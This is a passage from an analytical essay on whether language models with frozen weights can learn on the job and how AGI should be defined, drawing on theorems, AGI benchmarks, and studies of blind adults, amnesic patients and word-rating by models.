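It is difficult to establish that an idea lies outside what a model can represent, though. A matrix is a table of numbers with rules for combining it with other tables, and a model that had not learned linear algebra would still have representations of tables, numbers and rules. The idea of a matrix may therefore be a long combination of familiar parts, with a prior probability that is tiny but not zero. A hypothesis that starts at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ becomes a serious candidate after about a thousand observations that are each twice as likely if it is true as if it is false, and a textbook could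 supply those. The model would still have to find that combination among an enormous number of others, but this is a search problem, which more computation or better training might ease.

### Computing in principle

Several recent theorems concern what a model with fixed weights could compute with unlimited written reasoning. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), Li and Wang proved that a single transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation that a computer program can, as long as the prompt describes the program and the context is long enough.

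Real contexts have a fixed length, and Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that what a deployed system can compute therefore depends heavily on how the harness manages the context. If the harness only summarizes, the system's memory stays constant however long the job is, because a fixed-length context can hold only finitely many different texts. With a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible texts has about five million digits, so this limit alone hardly matters in practice. Storage outside the context can make the system Turing complete. If the harness can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever model it uses.

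Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a similar division. A single transformer with limited numerical precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of unlimited length, even with written reasoning, because its signals for position eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero. An agent that combines such transformers with a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation. They also proved that in a transformer with L layers and unlimited precision, changing one earlier token among n can alter the output by at most

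C (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where C depends on the model. The bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, so a single corrected line in an extremely long file would eventually have almost no effect. Since C could be very large, the formula does not say whether this happens at a million tokens.

None of these theorems refutes Byrnes, who grants that a model could imitate a Turing machine step by step without understanding what it was computing. They concern what a model could do with suitable weights, and do not show that training would find those weights or that the resulting model would learn from a reasonable number of examples.

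Speed is a further problem. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a formula for how many reasoning tokens a transformer needs to simulate each step of a machine, and without special measures the number grows with the memory the machine uses. Even if one token per step were enough, a deep Q network with a million weights needs at least a million operations per update, so a million updates would take at least a trillion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, writing them out would take more than 300 years.

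An agent with tools could instead write and run ordinary training code. The biologist's agent, for example, could train a small network to recognize macrophages. This would change only the small network's weights. The language model would have a useful new tool but would understand macrophages no better than before.

### A world larger than the agent

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed also think that learning should never stop, but they base this on their "big world hypothesis". In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore hold only a crude approximation of the world, which should fit the part where the agent happens to be. When the agent moves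 or its surroundings change, it has to adjust that approximation. No amount of training data or simulation can remove this need, because a simulation is always much smaller than the world.

When the interviewer suggested that chatbots learn through memory features and in-context learning, Sutton answered that their weights never change. Javed said more precisely that new context changes the model's state, but the model already learned how to respond to different states during training and learns nothing more. He accepts that some of what a system learns can stay in the context, as long as the weights can also change. He thinks current systems lack the ability to form new abstractions from experience and then plan with them.

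Sutton and Javed have a stake in this view because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. The hypothesis is hard to deny, but it implies only that an agent must keep adapting, and an agent can adapt by updating its files. To show that updating files is not enough, one must also argue that text cannot hold the adjustments or that a fixed model cannot use them, and those are the arguments above.

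Javed's best example concerns unlearning. Some people lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains gave up an assumption that had held for decades and rebuilt the skill without it. A model with fixed weights can read a note saying that an old assumption no longer holds, but the assumption remains in its weights, so the note has to override it in every session.

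### Notes, long contexts and 500 days

Most jobs do not require anyone to found a science. Supporters of what they call prosaic continual learning argue that context and notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task the agent writes a few short memories that stay in its context permanently, along with longer documentation that it can look up. On one set of assumed numbers, a model has a context of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. It does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, so the other half lasts

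500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

Supporters argue that by then the developer will have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. They also propose training models to write better notes. A fresh copy of the model would use the notes to attempt further tasks, most similar to the original task and some quite different. The training would reward notes for improving the results and penalize them for length. Supporters have not yet tested this proposal.

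Amodei has suggested something simpler, that in-context learning with a longer context might be enough. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasting, worked out what that would take:

15,000,000 tokens / 30,000 tokens per day = 500 days

Most people can become good at a new job in five hundred days. Nesov adds that the model would not need perfect recall, since a person who read a book a year ago keeps the skill and forgets the wording. He also says that the work would have to be mostly text and that the method might not work at all.

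The weak point is Nesov's figure of 30,000 tokens. The prosaic calculation allows 500,000 tokens for a single task, and at ten such tasks a day, 15 million tokens would last three days. His figure makes sense only if someone or something selects less than one percent of what happened. The long context is then a large file of notes, and it can lose information as other notes do.

Even if both calculations work, they are about storing information, while Byrnes's argument is about knowledge. He doesn't count long programming tasks as evidence of learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could finish them by recombining familiar pieces. His position is consistent, but it implies that a model can do a great deal of paid work without any of the abilities he says it lacks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's overview, takes a position in between.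 Larger models forget much less when they train on something new, but they are still disappointingly slow to learn an entirely new domain, given how much they already know. Notes that developers later train into the weights may be enough to fix this, or AI may need something closer to the brain, which learns on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

Supporters of the prosaic approach accept that notes do not make a model more intelligent, and that gains in intelligence come only with the next model. A company whose work uses familiar ideas may have to wait a few months for those gains. If the work depends on concepts that no model has yet, the company also needs someone to get those concepts into the next model's training.

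## The argument that performance on tasks should set the bar

The performance standard defines human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), only by the tasks a system can do. An insurer that wants its claims decided correctly, for example, may not care whether its software ever forms a new concept. A public dispute over whether current systems meet this standard began in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test.

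### Turing's game and Turing's child

The standard goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He expected that in about 50 years an average interrogator would guess right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. The interrogator judges only the typed messages, so voice, appearance and the way the machine arrives at its answers don't count.

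Later in the paper Turing suggested how to build such a machine, and his proposal was closer to the views of people who now insist on learning. He would program something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. He also discussed a puzzle that applies to frozen models. If a machine's rules determine how it will react to any history, learning cannot change those rules, so it is hard to see how the machine could learn. Turing answered that learning changes lesser, temporary rules while the basic ones stay fixed, and he compared this to the United States Constitution.

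A language model's weights could serve as the constitution and its notes as ordinary laws. Fixed weights would then not by themselves prevent learning. But Turing imagined the child's mind as a notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. A deployed language model is nearly the opposite, since most of what it knows is in its weights, which don't change.

### Capabilities and levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made Turing's choice into a principle, arguing that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. They observed that transformers perform well without learning as people do, and concluded that AGI does not strictly need brain-like processes. They graded systems against adults who have the relevant skill on most cognitive tasks, so a system's English prose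 is compared with that of fluent writers. "Competent AGI" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT at "Emerging", one level below Competent.

Morris and colleagues do not require a system to have a body, and they count what it can do in a test even if nobody has deployed it. They do require it to be able to learn new skills, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. But they proposed no test of this ability or any other, so a reader could easily think their standard covers only skills a system already has.

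Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that it does. They assume that people have general intelligence and judge machines by the kind of evidence that would persuade us that a person has it. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes three tiers of such evidence. The lowest consists of adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the best language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that the third requires more than human-level intelligence, since few people reach it.

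Much of the comment replies to objections, including the objection that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues answer that people would credit an alien with intelligence if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. The Hawking example is weaker than it looks, because he had a working body while he was growing up. It shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without movement. The alien example avoids this problem but is hypothetical.

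They treat inefficient learning in a similar way. A model may have an ability even if it needed far more text than a child does to acquire it, just as someone who took ten years to learn Russian can still speak it. This argument is convincing for a finished skill, but much less so when the ability in question is learning itself, because a slow learner who has to start a new job every year will spend much of each year doing it badly.

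Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of responding to each success by predicting failure at something just beyond it. Some critics have done this, but Patel and Byrnes have said throughout that the systems lack the ability to learn after release, and people can test for that ability.

A philosophical reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the *Nature* argument switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. This matters because the second term has picked up extra meanings. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" for superhuman or conscious machines. He separates how general a system is from how good it is, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general though barely articulate.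 By that usage, AGI arrived years ago, and a system can qualify even if it learns almost nothing on the job.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, set out the main alternative in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a fixed task with enough data or enough hand-written rules, so Chollet (2019) argued that skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

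intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

where every system has to reach the same level of skill. Priors are the relevant information a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is high when the test differs greatly from anything the system has met.

Supporters of language models often say that comparisons with children are unfair because evolution has prepared a child's brain for hundreds of millions of years. Chollet's formula allows for this by counting whatever evolution supplied among the child's priors, which are part of the denominator. A model's training text also goes in the denominator, whether as priors or as experience. But nobody can calculate these quantities. Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that would do a given job, which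 no general procedure can compute, and nobody knows how much of a genome or of a trillion tokens is relevant to a given puzzle.

He therefore also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), from puzzles meant to need only the basic knowledge that people have from early childhood. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test series, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Taken literally, this definition includes playing the saxophone, which Morris and colleagues would exclude as a physical task. It is also much broader than what the foundation's own tests measure. Its newest games measure efficiency by the number of actions a player takes in the game, so they don't count what the model learned beforehand. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, would count that earlier learning.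 He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason better.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to combine breadth of performance with learning. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten broad abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, and each counts for ten percent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. In one item from that part, the user asks the model for a balance sheet in the new format they discussed earlier in the week.

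Adding up the scores makes GPT-5's zero for memory look minor. A perfect memory score would have raised its total from 57 to 67 percent, and a system with nine perfect scores and no memory at all would get 90. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a related complaint, that an average lets strong abilities hide a missing one. If one multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero. That seems too harsh for a system that does so much useful work, but it shows how much the total depends on the way the scores are combined.

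The zero also depends on whether external notes count as memory. An agent with a folder of notes could pass several of the memory items, including one about recalling a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues would discount this, since they call long contexts and document search "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a weakness. They suggest that a real long-term memory might continually adjust the model's weights. Here they depart from the performance standard, because they are judging how the system remembers as well as whether it does.

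### Legg, Hassabis and the year 1911

Two founders of DeepMind take positions in between. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Shane Legg describes a scale from minimal to full AGI. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, which is a modest performance standard. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg directs the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI, with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the three define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition requires learning, which is one of those capabilities, but gives it a less central place than Chollet does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*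 (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the levels, likewise begins with a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. That September, Legg said it was too early to declare AGI achieved.

Hassabis has proposed a test to go with his definition. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A Chinese news article, 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), gives a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers.

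The test measures performance by whether the system derives the theory. But the cutoff prevents developers from getting that result by training on data that contain the theory, which was Chollet's worry. A model could pass with its weights fixed after training, by reasoning for a long time and keeping notes. Such a pass would be relevant to Byrnes's argument that fixed weights cannot build new understanding.

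The test's relevance is less clear, because many of the ingredients of general relativity were in print by 1911. Riemann had described curved spaces in the 1850s, Ricci and Levi-Civita had published the calculus the theory needed, and Einstein had connected gravity with acceleration. Byrnes could say that a successful model had only recombined familiar ideas. But if recombination can produce general relativity, most employers and physicists would not notice that a system was limited to it.

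A failure would be even harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a model trained only on that text might be too weak. Almost every person would fail too. The test fits Legg's full AGI, but it would be strange to require it of a system that only has to do a typical person's work.

### A machine with every answer stored

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to refute any standard of intelligence based only on outward performance. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. The judge can't tell it from a person. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

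Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store every sensible conversation. If even ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible conversations of 80 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument doesn't depend on building the machine, because it is about the concept of intelligence. He argued that two systems could behave identically in every test while only one of them worked anything out, so intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone.

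Block's objection is hard to answer as a point about the concept, but it has less force against performance as evidence. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to hold Block's list. If such a model does well in long conversations that nobody could have predicted, it must be computing most of its answers rather than looking them up. Doing well on short, predictable tests doesn't show this. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes train on data very close to the test, and advise evaluators to rephrase the questions.

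Block's machine would still pass if the test also required learning. Its list contains whole conversations, so its reply to the hundredth message can depend on a correction in the third, and a long enough list would contain six months of apparent improvement at a job. Chollet's formula gives the machine a score of zero, because its priors already include every situation it will meet and the generalization difficulty is therefore zero.

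### Training for every skill in advance

Patel raised a more practical doubt in his December 2025 essay. AI companies were paying for environments in which models rehearse particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. He argued that this would waste money if models were about to learn on the job as people do. He took the spending as a sign that human-level AI was not close, however well the models performed on the skills they had rehearsed.

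The inference is not very strong, because rehearsal would make sense even for a model that learned as fast as a person. People can learn on the job, and societies still send them to school. A company also has a reason to teach in advance that no school has, since it can copy a trained model to every customer. Teaching the model to use spreadsheets costs the same whether a thousand people or a million will use the skill.

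Patel's argument is stronger for skills that only one workplace needs, such as recognizing macrophages on one laboratory's slides. Training a system in such skills in advance is rarely worthwhile. A system could score well on a long list of common tasks and still fail at most of these skills.

Defenders of the performance standard can reply that learning a new job is itself a task. A person can typically join an unfamiliar office, take corrections for six months and end up about as good at the job as their coworkers. A system that cannot do this fails the performance standard. Morris and colleagues allow for such a test, since they want testers to keep adding new tasks and think a system falls short if it fails at something people can typically do.

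The reply is good, and it concedes a lot. Once the test includes unfamiliar jobs, with the same time and corrections a new employee would get, a fast learner and a strong performer are hard to tell apart. The remaining disagreement is mostly about training before the job, which Chollet counts against the system and the performance standard leaves out. An employer has little reason to care about that training, because the developer has already paid for it. Someone who wants to know how the system will do in a field with hardly any written record has more reason to care, because the training may not help much there.

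Such tests are also rare because they are slow. A six-month trial may take longer than the developer needs to release the next model.

### Where the system ends

Both standards apply to "the system", but people define that system differently. It may be a model in one conversation, the model with its notes, or the company that collects records of use and trains a new version every few months. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

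The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised a similar question about people in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what others would remember, and argued that the notebook is part of his memory. If so, it would be odd not to count an agent's folder as part of its memory. Chollet is stricter about what developers contribute. He distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers, because if the developers anticipated a problem and prepared for it, the intelligence may be theirs.

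Suppose an insurer starts to cover delivery drones and buys an AI agent to decide the claims. A human claims handler needs 200 corrected claims to reach 90 percent accuracy and then stays there. To meet the learning standard, the agent must reach 90 percent after no more than 200 corrections and stay there for as long as it lasts. To meet the performance standard, it must decide 90 percent of a fresh set of claims correctly in December, with each claim opened in a new conversation and no corrections given. All the numbers are invented.

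| What counts as the system | Corrected claims needed | Score in December | Learning standard | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 100 | 60% | Passes | Fails |
| The model with its notes | 500 | 91% | Fails | Passes |
| The company, serving 400 insurers | 40,000 | 95% | Fails against one handler | Passes |

Both rows describe the same product. Within one conversation, the agent learns twice as fast as the handler, but it loses everything it learned when the conversation ends. If acquiring a skill includes still having it the next day, the agent fails at both acquisition and retention. With its notes, it does the job well in December, after more than twice as many corrections as a person would have needed.

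The company needed far more corrections than one person does, 40,000 against 200, but it learned the job for 400 insurers, each of which contributed only 100. If every insurer trained its own handler, the handlers would need 80,000 corrections between them. By that measure, the company learns twice as efficiently as people do, even if each version of its model is frozen on the day of release.

This works only because 400 insurers have the same problem. If a single insurer covers drones and sees 300 claims a year, the company will never collect 40,000 drone claims, and the next version of the model will be no better at handling them than this one. The insurer then depends on what the agent can write down and use again. After a year the agent would still be 200 corrections short of the 500 it needs, while a handler who started on the same day would have reached 90 percent in about eight months.

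## Studies of what people and models learn from words alone

An insurer that depends on what its agent can write down needs words to convey what the agent learned. Psychologists have tested how much words can convey by studying people who know the language for something they have never experienced. Adults born blind are the clearest case, because they have heard people talk about colour all their lives.

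### Blind adults and appearance

Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has run several such studies. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, and asked them to sort the names into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile. The rank correlation between the two groups' counts was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked all the pairs identically.

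The experiment also tested how blind people learn what animals look like. If they mostly remember what sighted people tell them, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. Colour was by far the easiest feature for sighted participants to describe, and shape was the hardest. Yet blind participants agreed with sighted participants most about shape and least about colour.

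Blind participants seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Asked to pick the odd one out in shape from a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 percent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference worked better than sight for sharks, whose scales are hard to see. Among blind participants, 55 percent said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 percent of sighted participants.

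Blind people learn about shapes by touch as well as from words, so their knowledge of shape doesn't show what can be learned from words alone. Kim and colleagues could not rule out the philosopher John Locke's suggestion that a blind person can use a description of a shape because they have felt other shapes. A later study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), fits this explanation. Asked for silent gestures, blind participants produced a gesture less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but the groups did not differ for objects that people do handle.

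"Flamingos are pink" is a complete and accurate description, so the poor result for colour is also not a failure of language. Either nobody had told the participants the colours or they had no reason to remember them. Similarly, an agent's notes can leave out a fact that one sentence could have recorded.

A second experiment, reported in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), tested what people understand about colour in general. Only half of the 20 blind participants gave yellow as the common colour of a banana, while nearly all of the 19 sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour and two books not to. The groups also reasoned alike about gems and household devices from an imaginary island, which no participant could have seen. Bedny told the National Eye Institute, in *Blind People Can't See Color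 but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. Critics of written instruction usually expect words to convey facts better than understanding.

In a third experiment, reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory asked blind people, sighted people and a language model how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and only one object in each pair had a reason to be colourful. The researchers compared each participant's estimates with the average of a separate group of 40 sighted people. The correlation averaged 0.72 for sighted participants and 0.59 for blind ones. Blind participants gave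 reasons for their estimates, such as bright colours attracting children. Touch and hearing convey nothing about how many colours a book has, so this knowledge must have come from language.

Estimates from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers describe as trained only on text correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted participants. The model also gave more colours to objects that had a reason to be colourful, by about as much as people did. Its estimates of how much the two objects in a pair differed were similar to those of blind participants (0.60) but not reliably similar to those of sighted ones (0.23). Its explanation of its answer for the instruction manual included the words "most I've seen". Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 had inferred why makers use colour or was drawing on a vast memory of text about similar objects.

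### A sociologist among physicists

Blind people know about colour, a subject that everyone talks about. Harry Collins, a sociologist, tested whether someone could also learn a technical specialty through talk. He began interviewing physicists who were searching for gravitational waves in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all of their conferences. Collins (2016) writes in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that he could discuss the physics over lunch but could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build a detector. He calls the ability to discuss the physics interactional expertise and the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

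To test the first, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins, a sociologist, and another gravitational-wave physicist each answered. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the sociologist's. Seven couldn't tell, and two took Collins for the physicist.

By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year, so he repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32 without knowing who had written them. Three specialists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers from the specialists' department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. Years of talk had taught Collins more about this specialty than a scientific career in a neighbouring field had taught the astronomers. Two social scientists with no background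 in the field also marked the answers, and their averages for the four groups were all between 17 and 20. People outside a field apparently can't tell who understands it, so non-specialists should be cautious when judging a model's answers.

The tests used few people, and Collins, who proposed the theory, was also their main subject. They measured only what somebody can say about physics, so a high score is no evidence that Collins could have built a detector. Collins himself distinguishes between speaking a field's language and practising it. He argues that a language of tennis can exist only if a community plays tennis, but that someone who has never held a racket can then learn the language, including what it conveys about playing. A language model could learn the languages of many fields in this way. If so, it could do the parts of a job that consist of judgment and discussion, such as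 reviewing proposals or managing projects, before it could do the parts that need practical skill.

But Collins learned through years of conversation in which physicists could correct him, and his brain changed throughout. His success is evidence that words can convey a lot of knowledge, but not that a model with frozen weights could learn the same things from notes.

He also describes how the expertise faded. He thought the physicists were wrong about why a detector should be underground, but his own answer was ten years out of date. A frozen model's knowledge ages in the same way. Collins says a short conversation would have fixed gaps like this one. For a model, a note could fix them. Knowing whose opinion to trust was harder to recover. In 1996 a once-prominent physicist published a paper that looked respectable, but Collins found that nobody else in the field had read it, because they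 had stopped taking its author seriously. By 2015 he recognized only about 20 of the 45 people who were writing the emails he had saved. He thinks this kind of judgment takes years of contact to rebuild.

### What practice leaves behind

The best-known evidence that practice teaches people something separate from the knowledge they can state comes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Most people find this hard at first because the hand seems to go the wrong way. H.M. made ten attempts a day for three days. His errors fell steadily, and he began the second and third days with most of the skill he had gained the day before, although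 he did not remember doing the task.

People often compare a deployed language model to a patient like H.M., and the two are alike in that each new session begins with no memory of the last, as each of his days did. But H.M. retained skills he had practised without remembering the practice, while an agent with notes has a record of past sessions and the same underlying skills as before. Such an agent is more like the patients with Huntington's disease in a 1984 experiment by Maryann Martone, Nelson Butters and colleagues, in which patients practised reading words in mirror writing. The patients with Huntington's, which damages a different part of the brain than amnesia does, recognized the words well but improved slowly. Patients with amnesia got faster at a normal rate but were poor at recognizing the words they had read.

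These patients show that a record of practice and the skill it produces are separable in people, but not that a good record can never replace the skill. Nobody tested whether written instructions could have replaced H.M.'s practice. They probably could not have, but that may be because people apply rules too slowly, as with Polanyi's rule for cyclists. H.M.'s life outside the laboratory is better evidence for the sceptics. He had above-average intelligence and all the general knowledge he had acquired as a young man, but he needed other people to look after him until he died in 2008. His case suggests that systems with no lasting memory may be severely limited, but it is weaker evidence about systems that keep good notes.

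Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer compared instruction with practice in "An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation" (2006). Their participants moved a cursor toward targets that stood 45 degrees apart on a circle. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees, so that every movement missed. People who received no explanation gradually corrected for this over many attempts. After another group had missed twice, the experimenters told them to compensate by aiming at the neighbouring target. They hit the right target immediately, but began to miss it as they continued.

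The reason is that an unconscious correction was building up as well. The cursor's distance from the target is

error = rotation + aim + unconscious correction

With the trick alone, the error is 45 − 45 = 0 degrees. But the cursor still wasn't going where the participants aimed, so their motor system kept correcting even though the cursor was hitting the target. Once the correction reached, say, 10 degrees, the error was 45 − 45 − 10 = −10 degrees. The participants knew the rule and wanted to hit the target, but they could not stop the drift. Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry (2011) found that over several hundred attempts people changed their aim to compensate, and the errors shrank again.

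One sentence of instruction thus achieved immediately what took dozens of attempts through practice alone. Practice also built something that the sentence did not contain and could not switch off. The effect of the instruction may matter more for an agent in an office, since much of what a new employee has to learn is closer to "aim at the next target" than to the movement itself.

### Text-trained models and the senses

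A language model has no sense of touch, so it is in some ways a purer test of what words convey than a blind person is. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the ratings with those of several thousand people. Seven scales had no direct connection with the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned moving parts of the body, such as the legs or mouth.

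For every model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. The models did so in 16 of 28 cases on the scales unrelated to the body, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and movement scales. The researchers suggest that the models did worst on movement because people seldom describe movements in words, or because movement depends more on having a body.

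They attribute part of GPT-4's advantage to pictures. It improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to vision, and how closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement, compared with only 26 percent for Google's models. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with human ratings on the visual scale rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. It also rose from 0.38 to 0.58 for movements of the foot and leg, an increase that pictures explain less easily. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not published, and Hauptman and colleagues treat their version of GPT-4 as trained on text alone. Comparisons of better-matched models would be more convincing, but *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) describes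 the existing evidence on models trained with images as mixed.

Newer models rate words much as people do, at least when asked to. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.89. Larger models did better.

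In another experiment, the models named four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds, which were the senses and movement, feelings, other people, and mere verbal associations. They then compared how often each kind came up for each word. The correlation between the best model and people was only 0.37, against about 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and their answers were much more like one another's than like people's.

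The models, then, have most of the knowledge but don't use it as people do unless the question calls for it. Developers train models to answer in a particular style, which could explain this as easily as a gap in understanding could. The difference could still matter in a job. If a model editing a podcast points out an awkward pause only when asked, the producer has to know what to ask.

### Learning a language from one book

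The studies described so far concern what a model absorbed in training. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, tests what a model can learn from text in its context. They chose Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the internet. The materials were a linguist's 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 pairs of translated sentences. The models then translated 50 sentences in each direction. Tanzer, who did not know Kalamang, learned it from the same materials and took the same test.

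The researchers scored translations with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the character sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction, while Tanzer scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google put the whole book into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as Tanzer did.

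In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) doubted that this was a model studying a textbook. They pointed out that the test sentences were short and easy, that the human learner could learn from the test itself, and that Google had asked the same person to grade both the model's translations and their own. They also noticed that a grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples, and that nobody had tested the two separately.

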